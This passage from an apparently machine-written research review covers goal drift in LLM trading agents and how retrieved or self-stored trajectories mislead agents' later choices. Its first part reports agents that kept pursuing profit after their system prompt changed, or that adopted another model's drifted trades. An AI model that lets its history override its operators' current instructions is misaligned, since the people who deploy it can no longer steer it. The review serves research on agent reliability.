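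Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted more after longer profit phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted. It showed no drift through actions in 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Drift through inaction was usually greater than drift through actions. Without pressure to do otherwise, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks, but it kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. Each model's 20 runs for a given length started from the same recorded profit phase, so they don't show how much the results depend on that particular phase.

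Arike and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what in a long history caused the drift. In the first, they replaced the profit phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, so distance from the system prompt alone explains little. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' responses with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which they take as a sign of pattern-matching.

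The second result is weaker than it looks because an agent that copies nonsense can't call its trading tools, and leaving money uninvested counts as drift. A high score therefore shows that the agent copied useless replies, not that it kept pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues also compared the models' scores in this test with their scores in the full experiment. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, but each came from five data points, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

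A control in their appendix gives more convincing evidence about the role of the history. At the end of the profit phase, they emptied the agent's context but kept its system prompt and portfolio. Drift then did not increase significantly with the length of the profit phase. The agent had the same holdings and instructions, so the record of its earlier behaviour must have made the difference. The control doesn't show whether the agent copied its earlier actions or inferred a goal from them.

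### Newer models with an older model's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the trading simulation with newer models, in experiments that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. They measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the misaligned share, so a portfolio with 70% in the wrong stocks scores 0.7. An agent that corrects itself can return to zero, which the cumulative action score of Arike and colleagues doesn't allow.

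When the models were given a profit goal and stakeholders pressed for lower emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal during the 30-step run, while every newer model stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted 30-step runs for 10 more steps, using 10 random seeds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before they answer, usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

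Besides old purchases, that history contained approving news, which the simulation supplies in response to drift. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B cited the firm's growing reputation for sustainability as it kept buying green stocks. The model may have been responding to the praise as well as to GPT-4o-mini's trades.

In a goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini first minimised emissions for 16 or 32 steps, as the system prompt instructed. For the next 10 steps it should have pursued profit, and then a newer model took over. The table includes the goal-reversal test, in which each model continued its own history.

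| Model | Takeover after 30 drifted steps | Takeover, 16-step first phase | Takeover, 32-step first phase | Goal reversal, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Right goal, poorly pursued | Recovered | No consistent recovery | Switched |
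| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Right goal, poorly pursued | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Kept the old goal |

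After the 32-step phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they had inherited, so "no consistent recovery" often meant keeping the wrong stocks rather than continuing to buy them. In a similar run on its own history, Qwen3-235B named two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because nobody had told it to sell, although its system prompt required it to use the whole budget. The history may not explain this reluctance, since a new manager without one might also hesitate to sell an inherited portfolio. Giving each newer model the portfolio with an empty context would separate the effect of the history from that of inheriting the portfolio, but the takeover tests always gave the models both.

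Menon and colleagues had added a line to the prompt stating that existing investments count as part of the budget. With this line, GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which it struggled to do otherwise. The line made little difference for most other models. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

A second environment gave milder results. The agent orders an emergency-room queue and must put insured patients first, while administrators' messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible. When models continued from a history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable residual drift. After a goal switch, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. These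 experiments used five seeds. Menon and colleagues suggest that the results were milder because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, and that shorter runs or the models' own values may also have contributed. The agent can also reorder the whole queue in one step, and patients leave it without the agent's action, so less of the old behaviour persists outside the context.

### When the same model's old goal is replaced

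The goal-reversal test comes closest to a stale trajectory because the model's earlier actions were right when it took them, whereas the histories in the takeover tests already contained mistakes. Each model spent 15 steps pursuing a goal of maximising profit. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to call for low emissions, without adding a message about the change, and let the same model continue for 10 steps. They counted a model as switching if its average drift from the profit goal over those 10 steps was above 0.8. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely.

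Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked its stocks by growth and planned to put 60% of the new budget into BP and 40% into EOG, two heavy emitters, without mentioning the new goal. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether such models overlooked the edited prompt or gave more weight to what they had been doing. The GPT-5 models and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the new goal immediately.

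The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched well. In one transcript it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. Its decision was correct, but its account of the past was wrong, because those stocks had served the goal it had when it bought them. The edited system prompt no longer mentioned that goal, but the agent's earlier messages still showed it pursuing profit. No message told it that the goal had changed, so an agent reading both could conclude that it had made 15 steps of mistakes, or that the new prompt didn't mean what it appeared to mean.

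Menon and colleagues' results don't establish that a model's own messages influence it more than another model's, which is the expectation that led them to run the test. Standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but immediately dropped its own profit-seeking. The two tests also differ in their goals and history length, so a fair comparison would need histories that differ only in their author.

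### Reasoning and instruction-following as protection

Reasoning seems to help, though not reliably. In the reversal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed without thinking and succeeded with it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded either way, so the evidence that thinking helped comes from one model. When models took over after the 16-step phase, thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recover but not Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the standard models did some reasoning, because the trading prompt told every agent to reason out loud before deciding.

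Sinha and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning on request and reasoning learned through training. Asking standard models to work step by step did not stop planted errors from lowering their accuracy. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may push a model towards getting the answer right rather than continuing the text, and that dropping the thinking from earlier turns, as these models do, may weaken the influence of the past. The thinking that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

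Later results are less encouraging. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions and coding problems rather than agent tasks. In a set of 43 spatial reasoning problems, wrong answers presented as the model's own earlier replies lowered accuracy by an average of 37%. All three models got worse, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. The drop doesn't measure only copying, because a reply that appears five times without correction might reasonably count as evidence that the answer is right, if its source seems competent. However, the models could have checked the answer by solving the problem, and they often did solve it when the context contained no errors.

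A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over the user offers little protection against continuing old behaviour. Menon and colleagues gave each agent a profit goal in the system prompt and a contrary goal in the next user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Both Gemini 2.5 Flash versions usually followed the user. But in the reversal test, Qwen3-235B ignored the new system prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed it. A rule about whose instructions come first can't determine what a model does in that test, because the history contained old actions but no competing instruction to keep pursuing profit.

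These findings come from two simulations of a choice between two opposed goals, run with few seeds and with agents built on models from 2024 and 2025. They show that a model can perform perfectly on its own and still fail when given a particular history, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use or with later models.

### When continuing is the right choice

An agent's task usually hasn't changed, so continuing its earlier behaviour is a sensible default. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure from stakeholders often stayed on goal because they matched their own first responses. GPT-4o mini also drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, although most such differences were not statistically significant. Nam and colleagues likewise see no harm in a model's tendency to favour earlier answers when those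 answers are correct, but in their coding tests a correct sample solution usually made the models' programs less varied.

Earlier steps may also reflect a plan that the agent can't easily reconstruct. A van that has crossed the bridge should usually go on to River Lane, even if an agent planning afresh from the depot's map would choose the ring road. An agent that reconsidered everything at each step could abandon sound plans halfway through.

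Shortening an agent's history can help or harm its performance. Wan and colleagues compared agents that saw their full history with agents that saw only the last six rounds. Across eight environments, the short history raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 64.9. GPT-4o-mini's average barely changed, from 64.6 to 66.0, but its score in a maze rose from 62 to 82, while its scores fell from 62 to 52.5 on household tasks and from 45.5 to 37.8 on online shopping.

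## How retrieval selects trajectories from the wrong policy

Before a decision, a program can search a memory store of all past trajectories and put only the best matches into the agent's context, which is less crude than keeping the last six rounds. Most such programs pick the trajectories whose recorded situation most resembles the present one. A close match can still come from a behaviour policy that chose badly in that situation, or that chose well for a different task.

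### From a stored trajectory to the policy's input

Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, built an early system of this kind for agents in grid worlds, video games and robot simulations. It extends the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent steps and a target return. During training, the target is the return that followed in the recorded trajectory. When the network is deployed, someone sets a high target, and the network produces actions that would usually precede such a return.

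The system cuts each trajectory into windows of $C$ steps, where $C$ is 50 in most experiments. For each window it stores a search key and a value. The value holds the window and the next $C$ steps, which gives the network a record of what happened next. The key is computed from the window alone, because an agent searching in the middle of an episode has no future steps to compare with the stored ones.

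To compute the key, an encoder turns each state, action, reward and return in the window into a vector. The encoder can be a Decision Transformer trained on similar tasks or BERT, a language model trained only on text, and in the grid worlds the two did about equally well. Schmied and colleagues then average the vectors for the states and drop the rest, because this worked best. (The encoder reads the whole window, so an action can still affect the vectors of nearby states.)

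The agent's own recent steps go through the same encoder to produce a query. The system scores each key by the cosine of the angle between it and the query, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring windows. It then re-ranks these by

$$s = \cos(q, k) + \alpha\, u(\tau),$$

where $q$ is the query, $k$ the key, $u(\tau)$ a utility score for the stored window $\tau$, and $\alpha$ its weight. With the default $\alpha = 1$, similarity and utility count equally, since the system scales both to between 0 and 1. In training, $u$ is 1 if the window comes from the same task as the query and 0 otherwise. In use, it is the return of the whole episode that contained the window.

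The network usually receives only the top-ranked window, through extra "cross-attention" layers that let it use the retrieved steps while processing the current ones. A language model agent normally receives retrieved trajectories as text in its prompt instead.

### Same key, opposite actions

Suppose the delivery van has crossed the bridge and is waiting at the junction with a parcel for the hospital. Last year's log has ten trips that reached this junction on the same errand. Nine continued by Market Street and one by River Lane, which is faster.

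If the key consists of the task description and the states up to the junction, all ten trips have the same key, which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the query. A program that breaks ties at random and retrieves one trip will show the agent a turn into Market Street nine times in ten. If it retrieves four trips, the River Lane trip is among them 40% of the time. Adding past actions to the key wouldn't help, because the trips differ only in the action the agent hasn't chosen yet.

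Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that such ties were common when a search compared only task descriptions. Removing duplicates can make the problem worse. Schmied and colleagues discard a stored window if its key has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with another window's key, because near-copies teach the network to copy. Such a rule could discard all but one of the ten trips, and nothing in the keys favors keeping the trip down River Lane.

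### What ranking by return repairs

Ranking by return solves the problem at the junction without requiring any knowledge of who drove or why. The River Lane trip ranks first because it took 18 minutes in total, while the others took 35.

Ranking trajectories by return works less well when the return depends on something other than the choice in question. If the driver had stopped for petrol for 20 minutes on the River Lane trip before she reached the bridge, the trip would have taken 38 minutes and ranked last. Counting only the minutes after the junction would correct this, but the return of the whole episode doesn't separate those minutes from the rest.

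Luck causes a similar problem. In the two-door example, the left door pays out with probability 0.4 and the right door with probability 0.6. A demonstrator with a habit of going left pulls the left door 90 times and the right door ten times, leaving one record per pull. On average, 36 of the left pulls and six of the right pulls pay. All 42 share the highest return, and 86% of them are pulls of the wrong door, compared with 90% of the whole log. Ranking by return removes the failures but barely reduces the effect of the demonstrator's habit.

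Returns from different tasks aren't comparable either, since a 12-minute trip to a nearby pharmacy would outrank every trip to the hospital. Schmied and colleagues avoid this when the agent is in use by starting each new task with an empty memory and adding only the agent's own episodes on that task. But early on, every episode may have failed with a return of zero, so ranking by return can't distinguish between them.

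### How well the system worked

One of the test environments, Dark-Room, is a grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its coordinates and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. Schmied and colleagues trained on 80 goal positions and tested on 20 others, with 40 episodes for each. Their retrieval system earned the highest average reward in all three room sizes and was close to optimal in the smallest. In the largest room, it read 300 steps at a time, while the other methods read 1,600. A Decision Transformer without retrieval didn't improve from one episode to the next. In a set of mazes, the retrieval system was the only method that improved over 30 episodes, although it reached a reward of about 0.4 in new mazes, compared with 0.65 in those it had trained on.

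On robot tasks and video games, retrieval raised average scores on unseen tasks, but no method improved on those tasks from episode to episode. So the agents were not learning the new task from their own stored attempts, which was the purpose of the memory. Schmied and colleagues suggest that training on too few tasks may be the reason.

They also blame the training objective. A network trained only to predict the next recorded action never learns whether that action was good, so it may repeat a poor one. They link this problem to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. In Dark-Room, their agent imitated a successful retrieved trajectory and in one example avoided the route of an unsuccessful one, but in other examples it repeated suboptimal actions. They consider it unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they just copy it. As one remedy, they propose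 training a value function, which estimates how good each action is.

### Similarity against measured usefulness

In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar demonstrations are the ones that help. They used a simulated robot arm whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction. At each step, the policy retrieves the four stored frames that look most like the current view, each with the action the demonstrator took. They kept the policy's weights fixed and changed only the pool of demonstrations it could search.

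The first test replaced each task's 20 demonstrations with those of a different task. On eight tasks held out from the policy's retrieval training, success fell from 26.2% to 0.6%. On 12 "primed" tasks, which that training had included, it fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. In the paired episodes, the policy never succeeded with the wrong demonstrations where it had failed with the right ones. The policy therefore depended almost entirely on its context, even on tasks it had practised. With only these two conditions, the test can't separate the harm done by wrong demonstrations from the effect of losing the right ones.

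Choosing among demonstrations of the correct task is a harder problem. For each task, Li and colleagues drew 60 random pools of five demonstrations from the 20 available and ran the policy ten times with each pool. They then regressed the success rates on pool membership to give each demonstration a usefulness score. Because every pool holds five demonstrations, this score reflects which others could have taken a demonstration's place, unlike Run and Ding's formula for context validity.

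Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing five demonstrations, testing each method on new starting positions in 760 episodes across 19 tasks. The success rate was 66.4% with the most useful five, 55.7% with the most similar five, 55.5% with a random five and 43.8% with the least useful five. Choosing by similarity therefore did about as well as choosing at random. Within a task, the rank correlation between a pool's similarity to the test scenes and its success averaged only 0.10.

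Similarity identified the right task when the scenes looked different. The researchers mixed the demonstrations from each pair of tasks. In two pairs with different scenes, the five nearest demonstrations always came from the right task. In a third pair, the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, and about half of the nearest five came from the wrong task, as they would by chance. This is the junction problem in camera images, since the same view called for different actions.

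Measuring the demonstrations' usefulness took 600 trial runs per task, about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. A method that used less compute, trying ten random pools ten times each and keeping the best, achieved two-thirds of the gain. Selecting by usefulness lost its advantage over selecting by similarity with pools of ten, where the best and worst halves of the 20 demonstrations both include many from the middle of the ranking. But the five most useful demonstrations also outperformed the full set of 20 by 7.0 points.

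The scores can't reliably identify individual good demonstrations. When Li and colleagues computed them separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The study also covers only one version of one policy, in simulation. Because the scores measure how that policy performs on a given task, changing the policy or the task would require new trial runs.

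### Records from other tasks and other agents

Ferraz and colleagues varied the source of the records given to language model agents in two text environments, ALFWorld for household chores and ScienceWorld for school science experiments. They divided the task types in each environment into easy and hard. Their system stores whole trajectories, retrieves the two whose task descriptions best match the current task's, and puts them in the prompt under headings that mark them as successful or unsuccessful.

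The agents ran on Ministral 3-8B, a small open model. One version was fine-tuned on easy tasks in the ordinary way, and another on the same tasks with retrieved trajectories in its training prompts. The table shows their success rates on hard tasks, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Records in memory | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, trained with retrieval | ScienceWorld, ordinary training | ScienceWorld, trained with retrieval |
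|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Expert, hard tasks | 68.3 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Expert, five per hard task type | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Expert, easy tasks only | 29.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Stronger model, hard tasks | 65.6 | 90.2 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| First attempts at the same tasks | 31.1 | 60.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The expert is a scripted program. Its records of easy tasks were far less useful than those of hard ones, but compared with an empty memory they did little harm and sometimes helped. These mismatched records raised the success rate of the model without fine-tuning from 0 to 8.7% in ALFWorld and from 4.7% to 15.6% in ScienceWorld. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that records from another task can still show an agent how to format its actions and break a task into parts.

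Replacing the expert's records with those of the stronger model, Qwen2.5-70B, comes closest to changing the behaviour policy while holding the task fixed. With this change, the retrieval-trained agent did almost as well in ALFWorld but scored ten points lower in ScienceWorld. Record quality may explain the difference. In ALFWorld, 69% of the stronger model's trajectories succeeded, compared with 62% of the expert's. In ScienceWorld, 73% of the stronger model's succeeded, compared with 99% of the expert's. The stronger model's ScienceWorld memory was also smaller, but that is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the agent did at least as well with five expert records per task type as with the full set.

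In the last row, records of failure helped. All 61 first attempts in ALFWorld failed, and reading them doubled the retrieval-trained agent's success. That agent solves about 31% of these tasks with an empty memory, so the attempts apparently came from the model before fine-tuning, which solved none. If so, the agent benefited from records of an older, worse policy, perhaps because the prompt labelled them as failures.

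In ScienceWorld, the same kind of record did harm when it displaced better ones. Adding first attempts to the small expert memory cut the retrieval-trained agent's success from 54.7% to 14.1%. A first attempt has the same task description as the second attempt, so the search probably ranked the failed attempt above the expert's work.

Searching more often doesn't reliably improve the choice of trajectories. Ferraz and colleagues tried searching again at every step, matching on the interaction so far. This lowered the untrained model's success rate on hard ALFWorld tasks from 65.0% to 55.7% when it was given four trajectories from a memory of all task types. They suggest that replacing the trajectories leaves the agent's earlier actions in the context without the examples that prompted them.

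### Carrying a memory from task A into task B

In the tests so far, the researchers chose what went into the memory, but in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) let an agent fill its memory on one task and then carry it into another. In ALFWorld, task A was to put an object somewhere, and task B was to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a grid world with text instructions, task A involved going to objects, picking them up or opening doors, and task B was to find an object.

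The agent worked through 200 examples of one task and then 200 of the other, storing every episode, successful or not. Before each episode, it retrieved one memory by keyword matching. Hu and colleagues compared raw trajectories with "insights", short strategic advice that a language model wrote from each trajectory. They measured success on 100 test examples of the later task, averaged over two runs.

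| Environment and order | Stored as | No memory | Later task's records only | Earlier task's records too | Change from earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, A then B | Raw | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, A then B | Insights | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, A then B | Raw | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, A then B | Insights | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |
| ALFWorld, B then A | Raw | 95 | 92.0 | 91.5 | −0.5 |
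| ALFWorld, B then A | Insights | 95 | 97.0 | 94.5 | −2.5 |
| BabyAI, B then A | Raw | 70 | 64.0 | 71.0 | +7.0 |
| BabyAI, B then A | Insights | 70 | 65.5 | 73.0 | +7.5 |

Raw trajectories from task A made the agent worse at task B in both environments. One ALFWorld agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a trajectory about a bowl from task A, which lacked the one step that task B added, cleaning. The agent found a bowl on the dining table, wrote that "it's reasonable to assume it's clean", and put it in the fridge unwashed. The old trajectory was a correct record of a successful policy, and it matched the new instruction in almost every word.

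The harm fell mainly on tasks that the agent couldn't do without a memory, where it has more reason to follow the record. In ALFWorld, old raw trajectories lowered success on those tasks by 26.1 points but raised it by 4.6 points on tasks the agent could already do.

Old experience helped in several cases. In BabyAI, for example, raw trajectories helped when the agent learned task B first. Hu and colleagues suggest that experience of a harder task misleads less on an easier one. A trajectory in which the agent cleans an object and then puts it away still completes the simpler task, with one unnecessary step. Searching for objects is also useful practice for reaching them.

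With old records included, raw trajectories and insights scored almost the same on ALFWorld's task B, at 71.0% and 72.0%. Insights improved there because they had started much lower, and the best result, 80.5%, came from raw trajectories of task B alone. In BabyAI, the 7.0-point gain for raw trajectories only brought the agent back to about its score with no memory. The study has one pair of tasks per environment, and if the test episodes were independent, the standard error of a BabyAI difference would be about five points, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

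Retrieval can also select the wrong record when the memory holds insights. Hu and colleagues also stored each insight under its own key, with a description of when to use it, instead of bundling the insights from an episode. In BabyAI, carrying these over from task A raised success on task B by 15.0 points, but success on task A then fell by 10.0 points. The memory still held everything from task A, but alongside many similar pieces of advice about searching rooms. In a memory built from task B alone, the same insight was the top result for 88.5% of queries.

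## What happens when an agent stores and reuses its own behaviour

The agents that Hu and colleagues tested filled their own memories, so some of what they retrieved was behaviour that earlier retrievals had already influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this as a loop. In its simplest form, the agent handles task $x_k$ in three steps:

$$C_k = R(x_k, M_k), \qquad \tau_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_k, C_k), \qquad M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(x_k, \tau_k, y_k)\}.$$

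The retrieval program $R$ picks records from the memory $M_k$. The agent then acts, producing a trajectory $\tau_k$ with outcome $y_k$, and the program stores both for later tasks.

The behaviour policy of record $k$ is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_k, C_k)$, so the policy shifts as the memory grows, even if the weights stay fixed. Developers also replace the model, rewrite the prompt and change the tools. After a year, the memory holds records from many versions of the agent, and a search for similar tasks doesn't distinguish between those versions.

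An agent that copies its past behaviour can repeat an old version's mistake even after the model is replaced. In a hypothetical case, the first version of the route planner took Market Street, the slower road, on ten hospital trips. The company then installs a better model, which would always choose River Lane on its own. Each morning the new model retrieves one past hospital trip at random, copies it with probability 0.8, and otherwise makes its own choice. After 100 trips, it has taken Market Street about 59 times. If the company then deletes the old version's ten trips, about 59% of the remaining records still show Market Street, and all of them come from the new model. If the company deletes nothing, about 320 trips pass before Market Street's share of the records falls to half.

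### How closely agents follow their records

The copying rate in that example is invented. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how closely three real agents follow their memories, mostly using GPT-4o-mini:

- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four records for each.
- **AgentDriver** plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one record for each.
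- **CIC-IoT Agent** identifies types of network attack. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three records for each.

Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the tasks in the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's output was to the outputs in those records. As the memory grew, the running averages of both measures rose together, a pattern they call experience-following. This doesn't prove that the agents were copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

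They then compared four rules for adding records. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in parentheses.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
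| Add what matches the known answer | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Adding every run to memory made two of the agents clearly worse than adding none. Checking runs against known answers before adding them gave the best results, but this check stands in for a careful human reviewer, which many deployed agents don't have. Using a language model as the judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but lowered AgentDriver's success rate.

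Another test on AgentDriver gives better evidence that errors in the records cause errors in new outputs. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved cases the same but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the true paths. The agent did better with these error-free records from the start. The gap widened under the rules that added everything or relied on the language model judge, because the agent copied errors into new records. Under the strict rule, the agent using its own outputs started behind the version with error-free records but overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks, so correct answers are not always the most useful examples.

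### Deleting records by past usefulness

Xiong and colleagues also tested ways of deleting records. One rule deletes a record that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. Another deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it for more than a set number of tasks and the average quality of its work on those tasks is too low. The table shows performance and memory size when the same evaluator controls both addition and deletion.

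| Evaluator | Records deleted | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Known answers | Rarely retrieved | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Known answers | Low usefulness | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Known answers | Both rules | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Language model | None | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
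| Language model | Rarely retrieved | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
| Language model | Low usefulness | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Language model | Both rules | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Deleting records based on their usefulness helped all three agents when the evaluator had the correct answers. With the language model judge, it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points, probably because the judge's errors affected both what the agent stored and what it deleted.

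Many of the deleted records had passed the strict check when the agent stored them. Their tasks resembled the new ones, but the agent's new outputs differed from the stored ones. In the paper's conference version, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such records as executions that seem correct but can be unhelpful or even misleading as examples. They point out that evaluations of later tasks provide quality labels for stored records with no extra work, though this holds only if someone evaluates those tasks anyway.

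### Errors that a new summary regenerates

Many agents also store guidance derived from their trajectories, such as the insights in Hu and colleagues' tests. Suppose a summariser reads the old planner's trips and writes the rule "take Market Street to the hospital". Each time the planner retrieves and follows the rule, the error spreads, which Wang and colleagues call propagation. Deleting the rule stops propagation, but the trips the planner made under it are still in memory, and the summariser may derive the same rule from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

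Their design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no derived guidance. Before each task, it selects one of four ways to use the retrieved trajectories:

- give them to the agent unprocessed;
- extract patterns of action from successful ones;
- write a strategy from successful ones;
- write warnings from failed ones.

A program chooses among these options by their results on similar past tasks, with a small penalty for an extra model call and a bonus for options it has tried less often. It discards any guidance after the task. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the guidance can still influence the stored trajectory, so an error can return through that trajectory.

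Training consisted of ten rounds of 50 tasks on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage success rate on held-out tasks after the last round, averaged over three runs. The agents could read their memories during these tests but not add to them.

| Model | Benchmark | Trajectories | Derived guidance | Both (joint memory) | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
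| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
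| Gemma-4-31B-it | WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Joint memory scored higher than Anti-Persistence only for Gemma on ScienceWorld. The difference there was 2.2 points, and the standard deviation between runs for Anti-Persistence was 6.3 points, so either design could be better in that setting. Stored trajectories beat stored guidance in seven of the nine settings. Hu and colleagues found that short advice carried over to a new task better than raw trajectories, but Wang and colleagues tested on the same kinds of task that had filled the memory.

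A more direct test generated guidance in the same way but varied whether the agent kept it. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Storing guidance therefore hurt performance in these four settings, but the test doesn't show whether the harm came from reusing old guidance or from regenerating its errors.

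The evidence for regeneration, where harmful guidance leads the agent to produce more of it, is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a piece of guidance if held-out tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. They then traced each new piece back to the guidance that was in context when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. In most of six settings, new guidance was more likely to be flagged if some of the guidance it was traced to had been flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. But task difficulty could explain this without any inherited error, because guidance for hard tasks would look harmful in every generation. The audit also lacks group sizes and an explanation of how its error bars were calculated.

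### Scoring a record by the tasks that retrieved it

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, published at the NeurIPS conference, keep only successful trajectories and then score them by what happens when the agent uses them. The score of trajectory $\tau$ is

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)},$$

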